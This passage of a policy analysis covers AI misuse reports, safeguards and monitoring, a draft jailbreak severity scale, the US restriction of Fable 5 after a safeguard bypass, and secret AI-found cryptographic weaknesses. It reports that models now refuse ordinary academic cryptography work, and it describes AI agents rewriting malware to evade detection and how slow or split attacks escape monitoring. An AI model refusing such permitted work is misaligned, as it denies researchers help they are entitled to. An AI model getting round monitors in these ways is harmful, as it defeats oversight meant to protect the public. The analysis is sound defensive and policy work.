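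Outsiders can check the published articles and official denials, which are public. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that some claims of success come from the operators' own reports, and people reporting to their bosses have an incentive to exaggerate. OpenAI did look into the impact itself, but we have largely its word for who ran the accounts. Even a Category 5 rating measures how far a claim spread, not how many people believed it or voted differently.

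### A Russian espionage operation

The best-corroborated hacking case in Anthropic's report involves a group the company calls GTG-20006. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 mostly targeted Ukrainian and European officials, diplomats and makers of military drones.

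The hackers built AI workflows for nearly every stage, from registering web addresses for fake emails to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. One workflow checked whether security products recognized the group's malicious software. If they did, AI agents rewrote the software and tested it again until the products no longer detected it. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows.

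Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations that the group had targeted. The group stole mail from at least eight of them and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to send malicious software to guests. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies.

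Microsoft described the hotel method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did, so there is outside evidence that these attacks happened. Only Anthropic has provided evidence that Claude did so much of the work. Anthropic argues that attackers used to need time to replace a tool once security companies could recognize it, and that defenders are losing this advantage. This seems right for defenses that look for known code. Defenses that look for suspicious behavior, such as a program copying an entire mailbox at night, should remain more effective, since rewriting the program doesn't change what it has to do.

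### What these reports leave out

Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they show what is possible but not how common it is. Anthropic has also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. This figure includes only the banned accounts with enough detail to study, so it is not a count of all misuse, and a rise next year could come from more crime or better detection.

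A report on detected misuse can't include operators who were careful enough to avoid detection. The September report includes only one case in which someone misused a Fable or Mythos model, and it involved distillation. The stronger safeguards may have worked, but Fable 5 was public for only about two of the nine months covered, and the cleverest users of the best model might also be the hardest to catch.

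A developer could estimate how much misuse it misses by hiring people to stage fake operations. If its monitoring caught 120 of 200 staged operations (60%) and 30 real ones, there would be about 30 / 0.6 = 50 real operations in all, 20 of them undetected. Real criminals probably hide better than hired testers, so the true total would be higher.

No company can see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defenses also ran another model on an internal network, and Anthropic saw only the researcher's use of Claude. If bans push the most dangerous users toward open-weight models, misuse reports could improve without the world becoming any safer.

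It is hardest to know what would have happened without AI. Midnight Blizzard broke into US government agencies in 2020, before anyone had a useful AI hacking agent, so Claude probably made its operations faster and cheaper but didn't make them possible. Anthropic believes that lone criminals gained more, because they could now run campaigns that used to take a skilled team. That is plausible, but it is an investigator's judgment, because nobody can rerun the crime without the model to compare the results, as researchers could with the control group in the laboratory trial.

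### Thirty days of stored conversations

To monitor for misuse across conversations, a developer has to store them, which many businesses do not want. Banks, hospitals and law firms often buy AI under zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their prompts or the answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it stopped offering this by default for its strongest models and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. The change did not affect ordinary consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

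Anthropic's staff can't read the stored data by default. Automated systems scan it, and a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in limited circumstances, for example after the systems flag it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

These protections reduce the risk to privacy, but a hospital may break its own rules just by letting another company hold patient data, however well that company behaves. The chikungunya case shows the risk of not retaining data, since the platform used a service without retention specifically to hide what its customers were doing. A thirty-day window can also miss the pattern in slow work, because a researcher who takes one step every five weeks never has two steps in it. A developer could keep a brief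 risk record for longer than the text itself, although that record would also be sensitive.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise worked out with more than 100 companies. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords. Any warning goes to the customer's own staff for review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to provide people to deal with the alerts.

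This should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, because an honest bank wants to catch both and knows its own staff. It works badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A front company would receive the warning and learn which behavior to avoid next time. Anthropic could reduce this danger by offering the arrangement only to companies it has checked thoroughly and requiring them to report confirmed misuse. Smaller companies may also lack the staff to review alerts at night.

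OpenAI is testing a different approach with some customers. Its Private Safety Processing, described in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), automatically looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. The signal would alert OpenAI to a possible problem even if the customer would rather hide it, but OpenAI might struggle to tell a false alarm from a real one without seeing the text.

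Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was still rolling out in phases in November 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page says that until it is ready, eligible organizations can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal work. Real-time classifiers still check that traffic, but for now Anthropic has given up much of its ability to spot attacks that are carried out slowly and in separate pieces, whether by these customers or by anyone who steals their passwords.

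### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Developers learn of jailbreaks through monitoring and from outside researchers, and have to decide which ones are urgent. In June 2026, there was disagreement over a jailbreak Amazon researchers had found that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The US government considered it serious enough to restrict the model, while Anthropic considered it minor. Two weeks later, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the jailbreak's exact severity was still contested.

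In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company proposed a common scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic then published a draft for cybersecurity with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
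- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill in prompting it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores gives the level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if no quick repair exists, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, a jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

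The next table applies the scale to two invented findings.

| | Minor finding | Severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak does | Gets the model to explain how to attack one old printer | Gets the model to write working attacks on most common software |
| Capability gain | Low; slightly faster than a free tool | Highest; does work that takes an expert weeks |
| Breadth | Zero; one flaw only | Highest; works for many kinds of attack |
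| Ease of weaponization | Low; takes skilled prompting and many tries | Highest; works the first time for anyone |
| Discoverability | Zero; a researcher needed months to find it and reported it privately | Highest; posted on a public forum |
| Likely level | CJS-1 | CJS-4 |

The developer should respond to the printer jailbreak by thanking the researcher, adding the technique to the classifier's next round of training, and checking whether it can be combined with another known weakness. A filter rushed out the same day could do more harm than good, because it would also block honest programmers.

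The developer should respond to the public jailbreak within hours. It could send all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while it builds a proper fix, and search its stored conversations for anyone who has already used the prompt. It should suspend those accounts and warn the government, other developers whose models may have the same weakness, and the makers of any software under attack. If the stopgap fails, it should take the model offline. Anthropic has promised to begin temporary countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

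### Weaknesses of the scale

Adding the scores can rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. A well-known, easy jailbreak that barely helps anyone may score higher than a secret one that gives a few experts a devastating new weapon, because being well known and easy to use adds points. Reviewers can raise the secret jailbreak's score, but they can't lower the score of the well-known one. The secret jailbreak's score would also rise sharply if somebody leaked it, so developers have to rescore findings as circumstances change.

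Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. CVSS gave companies a common language, but many used it to decide what to fix first, which it wasn't enough for because it ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected computer does. The jailbreak scale has the same gap. A given jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a shop's chatbot. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer one owned by an independent group such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws.

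### Rewarding people who report jailbreaks

A severity scale is useful only if someone reports the jailbreaks. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks in some of its tests. Its newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, though anyone can submit a finding without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and report it to other developers. The program does not cover biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers says that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs entirely.

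Developers should pay researchers for the worst jailbreaks, which criminals might buy. Payment could rise with severity, from a token sum for CJS-1 to a large one for CJS-4. It should depend on what the technique can do and not on its discoverability score, because researchers would otherwise earn more by making their findings public.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described the scale as a draft in July, and Anthropic still called it an early draft on its own page in late November. No other developer or government appears to have announced that it uses the scale, so the next serious jailbreak could start the same argument as the one in June.

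## Government powers over release and withdrawal

A government can ask to test a model before release, ask the developer to limit or delay the release, or order the developer to withdraw the model afterward. The law may also require the developer to assess the model's risks and report them. In the United States, most of this is officially voluntary, but in June 2026 the government restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after their launch.

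### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government learned of their report, and on Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the requirement covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way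 to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored that model for some US organizations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

The order read export law very broadly. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without handing over the code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to cover such remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't. Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign person. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Now that the controls are gone, a court may never rule on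 them, and the next developer to get such a letter may not know whether it is lawful.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic spent the two weeks after the order reviewing Amazon's evidence. It reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration.

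Mayer Brown, drawing on press reports, describes a more serious bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. The two descriptions lead to very different ratings on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

| | If Anthropic's account is right | If the bypass exposed the full hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero; weaker models can do the same | High; few people could do this work |
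| Breadth | Low; several flaws and one demonstration | High; works on many targets |
| Ease of weaponization | Unknown without the prompts | Unknown without the prompts |
| Discoverability | Low, if only Amazon's researchers knew the technique | Low, until somebody leaks it |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-2 or above |

The rating depends mostly on capability gain. Anthropic's retests suggest that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but not what else someone could have got from Fable 5 with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. An independent tester could check this by giving 100 new hacking tasks to Fable 5 with the bypass, to Mythos 5 without safeguards and to an older public model. Then

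share of extra ability exposed = (Fable with bypass − older model) / (Mythos − older model)

If the older model solved 20 tasks in a hypothetical test, Mythos solved 80 and Fable solved 23, the bypass would expose 5% of Mythos's advantage over the older model. If Fable solved 65, the bypass would expose 75%. Nobody had such results on June 12, so a short pause was defensible. An eighteen-day pause is harder to defend, because the test should take only a few days.

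Most of what is known about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. Amazon does not appear to have published its report, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not disclosed the order. The government's account is known mainly from quotations of its letters. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that lifted the controls, in which Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license.

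The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order. CAISI could confirm or correct Anthropic's account by publishing its results.

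To fix the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier in close cooperation with the government. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, programmers now put up with more false positives for very little extra safety.

### Government testing before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for showing the government unreleased models. It also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on software flaws.

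Even before the new framework, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to receive their major new models for testing before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new framework goes further, but the administration has kept it secret. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials still would not discuss it.

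Public knowledge of Trump's AI framework comes mostly from people briefed on White House meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The government can review a model for up to 30 days before release. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it.

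The limits on employees protect against theft, but could make it harder to fix the problems testers find. OpenAI needed only a week to fix the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, and its engineers could presumably work on the model freely. Open-weight models trail in hacking by four to seven months, and a 30-day wait would also use up between a seventh and a quarter of that time, unless defenders can use the model during the wait. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to act on the results.

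The framework leaves out open models, even though a review before release would be most valuable for them because nobody can withdraw them afterward. The exclusion does spare small developers and researchers a burden, and an American review could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

Six companies signed a second set of commitments on September 29, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors up to a month before they know the standards. This accord is also voluntary, and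 its value depends on whether the auditors can publish unfavorable findings about the companies that pay them.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, calls the American arrangements a de facto licensing system. He gives his reasons in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created such a system, but thinks the steps together did. After the government restricted Anthropic's models, its requests to other developers carried an implicit threat.

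His best example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to open to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, OpenAI instead began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), described officials choosing which organizations could use new models early, which companies had previously decided themselves.

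The government denies that it licenses models. The June order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, and a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose such a requirement without a statute, and that the courts would block any attempt.

The denial accurately describes what the order requires. But a company whose best product has been switched off can't wait a year for a court ruling, so it has good reason to treat a request as a command. Conner is therefore mostly right about how the strongest closed models reach the public. VandeHei (2026) goes further in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reporting for Axios that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. That would settle the argument if confirmed, but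 he names neither the models nor his sources.

The American system lacks the protection that usually comes with a license. A drug company knows the FDA's criteria, has a target date for the decision and can challenge that decision. An AI developer outside the White House meetings may not know whether the framework covers its model. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," said Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit quoted by Fortune (2026).

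Favoritism is also hard to rule out while the criteria remain secret. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order was partly revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the government over military uses of Claude. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against this, since OpenAI had signed a contract for classified military work.

The remedy is less disputed. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wants clear rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. One version would let Commerce suspend a model immediately for seven days, but Commerce would then have to show a judge its evidence. That would have been fast enough for the Fable 5 case, and a court could have examined the retests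 while they could still affect the decision.

### Legal duties in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a hundred times the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 level. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

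A developer doesn't need approval before releasing a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and ask a developer to restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine in court.

China's 2023 rules require companies whose public AI services could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before launch. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, calls this a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may generate. It warns that vetting models before release would give a US president similar leverage.

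| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Strongest closed models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the riskiest | Public services that could sway opinion |
| Before release | Up to 30 days of officially voluntary review | Notification and the developer's own risk assessment | Security assessment and registration |
| Afterward | Export controls | Incident reports, fines, restriction or recall | Orders to correct or suspend a service |
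| Public criteria | No | Yes | Yes, largely about content |

The EU's system is the most accountable of the three and probably the slowest in an emergency. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and an evaluation followed by a formal request could take weeks. The EU system also covers the riskiest open models, which the American framework exempts.

No international body can order a model's withdrawal. In June, a council of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be only months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The council told executives to prepare but set no rules for releasing models.

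### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Withdrawing a model does little good if it has already made a dangerous discovery. Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics while testing unreleased models.

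The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the government about the findings, restricted access to them, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

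Anthropic had been more open in July, when its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. Publication also let other cryptographers check the work.

Keeping a flaw secret helps less when it is in an encryption method than when it is in ordinary software, because organizations have to replace the method in many programs and devices. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. If a hospital network needs five years to switch, secrecy protects it only if nobody else finds the same weakness in that time, which seems unlikely when two companies found weaknesses separately. A spy agency can also record encrypted messages now and read them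 once it learns how.

Vague warnings also cause harm. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing the AI companies' discoveries (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge the danger, while the price of Bitcoin plunged.

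### Whether to slow the research

Several news organizations reported that the NSA had also asked the companies to pause their work on breaking encryption. The Financial Times, as cited in Grubbs's *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), added that the agency wanted to limit further work to small teams cooperating with it. VandeHei says some officials feared China could steal the results. He also says the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

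It is still unclear what the NSA asked for and what the companies did. VandeHei did not know whether all of them had paused. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Reuters as confirming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused, but the joint statement does not mention a pause. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports of its request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

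The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts keeping a dangerous result secret while people assess it and prepare a defense, but she opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support her argument.

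Separating discovery from disclosure works only if the discoverer can keep a secret. If a rival state can steal the files, each new result may help the attacker first. That risk is a good reason for tighter security and small teams. It is a weaker reason to stop the research altogether, because the replacement encryption standards need testing too. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption. The attack isn't practical, but it would be much better to find a practical one before the whole internet has switched to the new standards.

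Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, worries about researchers outside the companies. Colleagues have told him that leading models now refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. He fears such restrictions could give the NSA the control over public cryptography that it has sought for decades. The agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. Its public call to replace the affected systems is evidence that it isn't keeping this one for its own use. Still, a few independent cryptographers should see the findings and help set a date for publishing them. A trusted access program could also let academics continue their work.

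### Preparing for the next order

Developers can prepare for some of this. They can run their own late tests during the government's review, agree in advance on who may repair the model, and keep evidence ready that compares any new bypass with what older models can do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have let Americans keep their access in June, but not a security team at a Ghanaian hospital. They might also make governments quicker to order suspensions, because fewer voters would notice.

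Many clinics abroad don't need the newest model, which reduces the risk to health care there. Penda's AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, and the June order covered only Anthropic's two newest models. Cyber defenders face more risk because they need the same abilities that worry governments. A delay can also protect people abroad if it stops criminals from using a new model against poorly defended hospitals.

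A program that depends on a restricted model should have a replacement ready. Suppose a tool prevents 20 serious errors a day across a country's clinics and goes offline for 18 days (invented numbers). Without a replacement, clinicians make 360 errors that the tool would have prevented. An older model that is three quarters as effective reduces that to 90 if the clinics have already tested it, or to 195 if they need a week to test it first.

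Governments can limit the damage too. The Amazon report concerned hacking, so Commerce could have asked Anthropic to block a wider range of cybersecurity requests while experts tested the bypass. It could also have exempted hospitals and relief agencies abroad in its first letter, as it exempted selected partners two weeks later.
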